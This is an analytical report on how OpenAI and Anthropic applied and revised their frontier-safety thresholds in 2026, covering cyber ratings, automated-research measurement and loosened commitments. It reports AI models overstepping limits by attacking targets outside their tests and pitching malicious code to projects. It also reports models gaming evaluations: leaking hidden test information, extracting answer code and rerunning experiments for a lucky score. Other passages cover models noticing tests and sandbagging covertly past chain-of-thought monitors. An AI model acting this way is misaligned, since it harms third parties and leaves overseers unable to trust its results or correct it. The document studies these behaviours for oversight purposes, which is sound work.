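If the promise took effect on 7 August, OpenAI's position is much weaker. That day's announcement listed new controls only in general terms, though OpenAI could argue that the list specified the safeguards at once. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had spent the weeks since the breach defining stronger security requirements and had started to put them in place. It held back its largest training runs for longer while it "established higher bars" for their safety and security. OpenAI was therefore still working out parts of the standard while it trained Astra, which the pledge was supposed to prevent.

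The wording supports the later date, since the pledge covers models that are Critical, not models that might be. OpenAI's practice in biology supports the earlier one, because doubt had been enough for it to apply High safeguards there. In August it again added safeguards because of doubt, but it did not apply the halt, the most burdensome requirement in the framework. This is what one would expect if a company demands more proof before taking more burdensome measures.

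The restart on 28 August is harder to defend than the partial pause. The large run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, which would presumably be more capable, and OpenAI resumed it four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. If OpenAI had made the determination first, it would have had to explain publicly why its safeguards for development already met a Critical standard. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it delayed the finding for this reason, and expert tests that last for days take time to arrange and check. It also kept the run on hold until it had put new requirements in place, which is close to what the pledge requires. A formal halt might have had the same practical result, but it would have given outsiders a decision to examine.

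OpenAI has not said exactly when it finished specifying Critical-standard safeguards. It listed controls on 7 August, described them more fully on 18 August, reported that the requirements for the large run were in place by 28 August, and called the safeguards sufficient on 1 September. OpenAI judged internally that they were good enough for release. Staff wrote a Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and leadership decided.

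### How well the safeguards performed

On a fixed set of prompts written to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The gap probably overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half of them came from an automated attacker that the company had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to resist a single attacker. The test did not include the separate monitors that can block an answer after the model has agreed to give it. Four private testing organisations attacked the model and its monitors together, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added defences against them.

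A Critical model might also attack someone without a user asking it to. To test for this, OpenAI recreated the situation behind the Hugging Face breach. It gave models some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test from that incident, and placed nearby a vulnerable server from which they could steal an answer. With its safeguards off, Sol attacked the server in more than half of the runs, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that passing such tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

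The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra was less reliable in simulations of difficult hacking tests where someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the test, for example by inventing identities and offering malicious code to open-source projects. When AISI made the instructions more explicit about staying off the internet, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra went after outside targets more often than earlier OpenAI models. This result contradicts OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date" in a situation much like the one that led to the July breach.

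Astra often suspected that the institute's tests were simulations, so it might behave better in a real environment. But the institute noted that other companies' models had taken unauthorised actions after wrongly describing parts of their environment as simulated. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and saw little misbehaviour, but at the highest reasoning setting Astra mentioned being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

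### The fall in monitorability

OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The company admitted that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra writes out less of its reasoning and omits more of the evidence monitors need.

Astra can also control its written reasoning. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following a rule about how they wrote their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For passages of similar length, Astra followed the rule 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. The UK institute found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems with a time horizon of about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warned that familiar problems might have inflated the result.

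In another experiment, OpenAI told the models to do badly on questions about dangerous capabilities and to hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11 per cent with Astra. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, and Astra may rarely try this unprompted. Monitors that can also see a model's actions do much better when those actions are plainly harmful. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted server, such a monitor caught every successful attack. Deliberate failure on a test is much harder to detect from actions because it looks like a lack of ability.

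That weakness weakens findings that a model is below a threshold, including OpenAI's finding that Astra is not Critical in biology. It does not undermine the finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, because a model cannot break into a browser by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. This is a new if-then commitment, but the company did not state the limit.

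### Did the commitment work?

OpenAI presented the episode as its framework working as intended. Boaz Barak, one of its safety researchers, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Much supports this view. The company published its doubts within a day, delayed a major product by several weeks and accepted a large computing bill for monitoring. It also limited access to cyber functions that it hoped to sell, when Forlini was describing defensive security as a critical source of revenue for OpenAI. According to Axios, this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

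Critics argue that OpenAI graded itself. A blog post, *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), complains that each company "measures with its own ruler" and that the Critical label doubles as advertising. The advertising charge is weaker, because OpenAI didn't give most customers access to the abilities that earned Astra the label. The complaint about measurement is harder to answer, because OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted the threshold, wrote the safeguards, decided when training could restart and judged the result.

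Anthropic, judging its own models, reached a different conclusion from OpenAI. Axios reported that Anthropic had also found evidence of its models breaching real systems during tests. Yet Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Either company could be right about its own models, but there was no common test or outside ruling to settle the question.

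OpenAI let outsiders examine Astra and published some unwelcome findings, but none of the outside testers whose results it published ruled on whether the safeguards met a Critical standard. Irregular measured what the model could do. The UK institute tested how the model behaved and measured abilities that could help it evade monitoring, such as solving problems without written reasoning. The institute did not directly test whether Astra could evade monitors, and it made no claim about how well monitoring works on the model overall. OpenAI released only a summary of the Safeguards Report its leaders relied on, because the full version could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep the report from the public, but not a reason for the company alone to decide whether the report's argument is sound.

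## The automated AI research threshold and the limits of measurement

OpenAI could defend its rating of Astra by describing a browser that the model had broken into. There is no such clear event for AI research, because it has many parts and researchers already give models a large share of the work. Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for this ability because it could start a feedback loop in which each generation of models helps build the next one faster. Anthropic repeatedly found during 2026 that its models were below the threshold, but by then most of the tests behind such findings were no longer useful because the models had become too good at them.

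The danger from automated AI research, unlike the danger in biology, does not depend on somebody misusing the model. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) says that a country with a self-reinforcing lead in AI could turn it into a lead in weapons and surveillance, and that models with dangerous goals could do unlimited harm if they were doing most of the research. Anthropic thought the stakes could be several times those of any other risk it assessed.

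### What the thresholds measure

In Anthropic's thresholds, R&D stands for research and development. Anthropic replaced its older pair of thresholds during 2026. OpenAI's definitions come from its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which calls the category self-improvement.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (until February 2026) | "Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" |
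| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (until February 2026) | Cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| Anthropic, by April 2026 | Replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress (for example, double its pace) by automating research |
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would if every OpenAI researcher had one as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
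| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automate AI research, shown either by a research agent better than human scientists or by a new generation of model arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security and write an "affirmative case" in which it identified the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop states from stealing the model's weights, but Anthropic had not worked out the other safeguards in detail. OpenAI's promise to halt development applies at the Critical threshold for self-improvement, as it does for cybersecurity.

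Some of these definitions compare a model with a person, and others concern the pace of progress. A developer can make the comparison before relying on the model, but it can observe a faster pace only after the model has been in use for a while, when the feedback loop may already have begun. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, Anthropic explained that it counts only acceleration that AI causes, because a company may also move faster after hiring more people or buying more computing power. Applying that definition requires an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

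### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Anthropic had designed its research tests to show when a model was below the threshold, so passing them meant only that the model needed a closer look. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the tests by the time Anthropic released it in February 2026, and Mythos Preview did better still.

| Test | Level set by Anthropic | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
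| Making low-level code run faster | 300×, about 40 hours of expert work | 190×, or 427× with an experimental scaffold | 399× |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4×, about 4 to 8 hours | 34× | 52× |
| Forecasting (error, so lower is better) | Below 5.3, about 40 hours | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex tests, about 40 hours | 66% | 77% |
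| Scaled-down research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's result on the first test, so the model had some ability that Anthropic's usual tools did not bring out. Nobody knew how much more a better scaffold would reveal. Opus 4.6 also narrowly missed the mark on an easier test, which belonged to an early checkpoint well below the research threshold. It solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software problems and needed 22.5. That it failed this test but passed harder ones suggests that the marks do not lie on a single scale of ability.

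Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card that a misaligned model could influence its own measurement in this way. It did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, in which it had found no dangerous goals.

Because the tests were no longer informative, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools were more than 50 per cent likely to turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the models' heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research and maintenance roles.

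Eleven of the 16 said replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Some of these last five had given other answers inconsistent with that view, for example that the model probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16.

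Anthropic had good reason to question contradictory answers, but it followed up only with the people whose answers suggested that the model had crossed the threshold. Some of the other 11 might also have misread the question, or changed their minds in the opposite direction. Anthropic had not decided in advance what survey result would mean that the model had or had not crossed the threshold. It said only that it would expect a model at the threshold to receive many positive answers across most or all areas of its work.

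The typical staff respondent thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, with estimates of the gain ranging from 30 to 700 per cent. Some said the model could finish a junior researcher's week of work in less than a day with some human guidance. But staff reported that it struggled to manage a vague week-long task by itself, to revise a plan after learning something new, and to judge which work mattered to the organisation. These are large parts of a researcher's job, but Anthropic's automated tests mostly omit them because the tests consist of well-defined problems that a computer can score.

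Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but it called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed itself in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult". It expected that models in the near future could cross the threshold, so on 10 February it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that it intended to meet the standard for the affirmative case. The model already had ASL-3 security, so Anthropic had taken both of the steps that crossing the threshold would have required, and a wrong determination would have made little practical difference. The company had promised such reports for all models stronger than Opus 4.5 so that its compliance would not depend on judgments this subjective.

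Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the use of a staff survey with "Yikes". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on his blog thezvi, he wrote that Anthropic was probably right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its system for deciding this had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

### METR's review

Anthropic used the same survey again in its February *Risk Report*, which concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It then gave METR the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic could veto, agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

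The most damaging criticism is that the lowest probability staff could select was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 45 per cent, Anthropic would have reported the same result. An answer that covers any chance from zero to just under 50 per cent can't support a claim that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option such as less than 1 per cent, or letting people write in any figure.

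METR also thought the form might have nudged staff towards low answers. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and opened with a statement that the answers would help rule the next safety level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording a minor problem and found no sign that Anthropic had pressed staff hard in the follow-up conversations, though it had seen only summaries of them. It was more worried about whether staff can judge AI's effect on their own work at all. After running randomised trials of how AI affects software developers, METR doubted that such judgements are well calibrated, especially when staff must imagine the best use of a model they have barely tried.

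Anthropic's argument treated full automation as the danger point, which left a gap that better survey questions would not have fixed. METR described a case where models do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people choose the direction of research. This would fall short of full automation, yet progress might speed up enormously. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, though it thought the assumption was probably correct.

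METR published two versions of its review. The original covers the *Risk Report* as it stood on 27 April and makes the significant complaint that Anthropic counted one of the five people it had contacted as a no, although that person never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50 per cent and one missing. The original also objects that staff had considered only "modest" improvements to scaffolding, a word that the *Risk Report* omits. METR dropped both points from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, and it advises readers to use the original.

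A single missing answer does not change the overall conclusion, but Anthropic had described its finding as unanimous. METR found the mistake only because it could see unpublished details of the follow-up, so someone relying on the public documents could not have found it.

METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and by April the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the evidence in the *Risk Report* alone. Months of public use are strong evidence, but this evidence isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release a model, or at any point for a model it never releases.

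### Mythos Preview and the speed of progress

By April, the test in Anthropic's policy was whether a model could replace the whole research staff or dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could do neither, but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

Anthropic surveyed 18 people this time. One thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent chance of becoming one after three months of work on scaffolding. At most five of the 18 therefore gave a positive answer, compared with five of 16 for Opus 4.6 before the follow-up. Anthropic suspected that the new numbers would also fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had in February, but it did not follow up. Mythos Preview was a much stronger model, as Anthropic's other measures showed. The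 samples are too small for a firm comparison, but a survey whose results barely change after such a large improvement is a poor way to detect when a model crosses the threshold.

The main evidence was Anthropic's experience of using the model daily. Its Responsible Scaling Officer talked to staff, observed their work, and judged that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing researchers, particularly senior ones. Anthropic admitted that the basis of this judgment was hard to explain to outsiders, and gave examples of the model failing to help. In one, the model finished speeding up some code, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best. In another, it gave two confident but contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own software worked, and a single test then proved the second one wrong.

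Such examples show that a model lacks a good researcher's judgment, but they don't show how often it fails or how much it contributes when it succeeds. An outside group gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and test those insights, even on a simplified version of the problem. They also thought the problem was unusually well suited to AI because the model could quickly check whether an idea had worked.

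To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single index and plotted its best models over time. The line became steeper as it approached Mythos Preview. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic split the line. Most of that range is above a doubling, so Anthropic had to explain why AI was not the cause.

Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances behind the model, who said that AI had given them no significant help. Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself, and found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought. The slope also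 reflects the help that older models gave in building Mythos Preview. How much Mythos Preview would speed up work on its own successors was still unknown, so a model would tend to cross a threshold based on this measure only after it had helped build the next one.

Anthropic's remaining argument was about productivity. Staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as with no AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas, so four times the output does not mean four times the progress. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if productivity rose by roughly ten times as much as staff had reported.

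In a simple model, progress speeds up by a factor of *U* to the power *e*, where *U* is the gain in productivity and *e* measures how strongly progress responds to it. If progress doubles only when productivity is about 40 times higher, *e* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain in productivity makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. But if *e* were 0.5, the same gain would double the speed of progress and meet the threshold. The finding therefore depends heavily on *e*, which is hard to measure, and on staff estimates of their own productivity, which METR had just given reasons to distrust.

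Anthropic moved closer to the threshold in its next risk report, published in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products, and that the company considered AI to have made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic described a doubling as only a possible early warning. Its most serious worry, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was a runaway process that could produce the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in computing power within a year.

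The August report also introduced CoBench, a test based on problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. It measures how often a model can find a problem's underlying cause, and it leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. An unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for the later Mythos 5. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85. CoBench improves on the February tests because models still have room to do better and Anthropic has named a score that would worry it. But Model 2's lead over Mythos Preview looks larger on CoBench, where it was eight points, than on Anthropic's general index, where it was only about a month of normal progress.

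Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2. There will therefore be no public record for Model 2 like the one that reassured METR about Opus 4.6, although Anthropic's own researchers can use the model for the kind of work the threshold concerns. Anthropic did release Claude Fable 5.1, and again concluded that it was well below the level of the company's human researchers and that the model's contribution to the pace of research followed existing trends. METR's test results were consistent with these conclusions.

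### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure of a model's ability to work by itself is the time horizon, which compares models with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR collects software tasks and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. It then runs the model on them and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. One way to write the curve is

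chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one-half, and *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A horizon of 10 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 10 hours. It does not mean that the model itself can work for 10 hours.

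When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had to decide how to count attempts in which the model cheated, which it defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark the final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR's estimate for Sol changed greatly depending on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

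| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Assuming a 40-hour working week, the estimates range from less than a day and a half of work to more than six weeks. The top of the middle range is over five years of full-time work. The estimates vary so much partly because the test contains few very long tasks, and Sol cheated on several of the most informative ones. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for those tasks, so it had to fit the curve mainly to shorter ones.

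None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model for defeating the test rather than doing the work. All three figures also depend on METR catching the cheating, because an attempt it missed would count as an ordinary success. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

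Under a rule-out standard, the highest plausible estimate matters most, and little could be ruled out from Sol's time horizon. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI ability, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that Sol follows the trend, and a threshold for sudden acceleration is meant to identify models that depart from it.

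METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to see. OpenAI's monitoring had also caught the model misbehaving inside the company, and OpenAI had told METR. METR thought more serious misalignment would probably have been discovered in the same way. It would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. Cheating raises a model's score, but models can also deliberately underperform in tests, and a low score then doesn't show that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

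### Acceleration that a trend line can miss

Anthropic also uses its index of model ability to rule out acceleration. The Mythos Preview system card states that if overall ability is not improving faster than before, Anthropic can be reasonably sure that AI is not speeding up progress.

But the same document assumes that research effort brings smaller returns over time, so progress might have slowed without AI. Suppose the pace would have fallen by half without AI, and AI doubled it. The index would rise at the same rate as before, even though AI was responsible for half of the progress.

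Whether progress has crossed Anthropic's threshold could then depend on the baseline. Mowshowitz quotes the August report as measuring a doubling "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", while Benzinga describes a comparison with the speed of research without AI. In the example, progress has not doubled compared with the past, but it is twice as fast as it would be without AI. The comparison with the past fits Anthropic's main worry better, because a runaway loop would make progress accelerate. The comparison with a world without AI shows how much a company depends on its models to build the next ones, which affects how well people can still check the work. To make this second comparison, a company would need evidence that outsiders rarely see, and METR has proposed working with developers to analyse how much automation is speeding up their progress.

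## How companies rewrote their commitments as models approached the thresholds

A company that finds a threshold hard to apply can rewrite it. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that its threshold for automated AI research would not be met if AI was only making up for a slowdown in other sources of progress, and changed the definition accordingly. The revised policy was its fifth version in less than five months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also revised their frameworks, and some of the most important changes loosened an obligation when models were close to triggering it.

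| Change | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only models that score medium or lower once safeguards are in place | Release High models with sufficient safeguards; "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard explicitly excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Excludes "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |
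| Anthropic, February 2026 | "Not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Recommends such safeguards to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (wording of July 2026) |

### Anthropic's changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include a security standard that defines which attackers must not be able to steal a model's weights. Insiders, such as employees, are the hardest to stop because they already have access. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) changed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders of any kind, or insiders working for a state. This version took effect on 14 May, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time. On its website, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

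Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog, which also appears in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The biological threat it had in mind was large numbers of people using an unprotected model. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. In automated research, it saw the main danger as sabotage by the model itself, which does not depend on theft.

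This is a reasonable argument about likelihood, but a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unprotected model. Anthropic also cited no new evidence, so it could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard. It did not say whether it could have met the earlier standard in time for Opus 4. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the company corrected a flawed rule or removed one it was about to break.

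Six weeks earlier, in version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic had dropped another promise from its first policy, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It replaced this with a promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. If the old promise had still applied in May, activating ASL-3 would have raised the question of whether the tests for ASL-4 were ready. The changelog describes both promises, but Anthropic announced only the new one on its web page.

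### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, calls the new version the policy's most significant update so far.

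The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The most demanding safeguards are now in the second group. For automated research, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model, and that the developer's own chief executive could not cause one by misusing it. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish the results.

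Two new kinds of document support the plan. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals that are "not hard commitments" and that it will grade itself on. In Risk Reports, published every three to six months, it explains why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. It also stopped listing the exact safeguards for future capability levels, which it had found "overly rigid".

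Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

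The other reason was that the thresholds had been hard to apply. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a news summary, quotes the company as finding them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that ruling out its research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company reviewed its policy and found that the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology. The company also listed successes, including the ASL-3 safeguards and the adoption of similar frameworks by OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

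The two reasons support different changes. Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to replace a fixed list of tests and safeguards with a reasoned argument about risk, as Anthropic did. They are a weak reason to drop the pause, because a company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Only the argument about competition supports dropping the pause, and it would apply equally if the thresholds were clear.

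Anthropic also set a much higher research threshold in the rewrite, replacing the one it had struggled to rule out for Opus 4.6 earlier that month. It kept a separate category for models that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, and promised to assess that danger in its Risk Reports.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected on thezvi that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release models based on arguments it found reasonable. He also complained that it had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, and the May 2025 change did look that way from outside. Anthropic's best defence is candour. If it would not have stopped while its rivals continued, governments and the public are better off knowing this than relying on a promise it would have broken. But to make this defence, Anthropic has to admit that the earlier promise was less reliable than it had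 seemed.

### What Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. The main commitments apply only to what it calls a highly capable model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
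| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that its risks are contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments do not cover the situation Anthropic considers likely, in which several companies are about equally advanced and at least one has weak safeguards. Neither of the first two commitments would apply, because Anthropic would not have a significant lead and its competitors would not all be safe. The company says it would still "strongly consider pausing" in cases the table does not cover. In version 3.1 it made clear that it remained free to pause, but this does not commit it to pausing.

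Anthropic added a check for cases where it decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models pose much the same risk anyway. In those cases, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily approve.

### The amendments after version 3.0

Anthropic called version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, mostly a clarification. Version 3.0 had defined a dramatic acceleration as one large enough to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning.

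Doubling the pace of AI progress would achieve much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose that in a normal year more computing power triples the effective scale of AI development and better methods triple it again, a ninefold increase. A year at double the pace would then bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold increase. In the simple model described earlier, with an exponent of 0.19, doubling researchers' productivity would make progress only about 14 per cent faster.

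Anthropic's choice fits the original wording, which refers to progress. Staff typically thought that the company's existing models had at least doubled their productivity, so under a productivity threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain why those models had not already crossed it. On its website, the company wrote that neither of its two updates significantly changed the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

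In version 3.4, effective from 8 July, Anthropic specified the baseline for measuring progress. To meet the threshold, progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it has observed without such help. AI that only offset a slowdown could meet the first condition but not the second. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might just continue in this case, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a sensible account of the danger, though requiring both conditions also makes the threshold harder to reach. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

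Some other amendments strengthened outside scrutiny. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed material from a public report. It also narrowed internal access to the complete report, which Anthropic must now share with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely.

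### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI made its commitments depend on competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did, by adding its clause about less careful rivals to the *Preparedness Framework*.

Fortune collected reactions at the time. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, said that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests for fine-tuned models, which are versions given extra training for a particular purpose, though he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

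Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now release high-risk models, when its previous limit was Medium. This overstates the change, because the 2023 limit applied to a model's score after safeguards. A model now rated High might have scored Medium under the old system if its safeguards were good. The clause about rivals was a more serious change because it allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards.

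OpenAI's clause is nevertheless stricter than Anthropic's later policy in one respect. OpenAI must meet its ordinary requirements unless it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has changed the situation. Anthropic must delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence that its competitors are safe. When a company knows little about its rivals, OpenAI's rule keeps the safeguards in place, while Anthropic's lets development continue. This uncertainty will be common because rivals' safeguards are often secret.

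Both approaches also rely on the company's own judgment of its competitors' safeguards. OpenAI decides whether they are "comparable", and Anthropic judges them "as far as we can tell". An outsider who wanted to check either judgment would need to know about the safeguards at both the company and its competitor.

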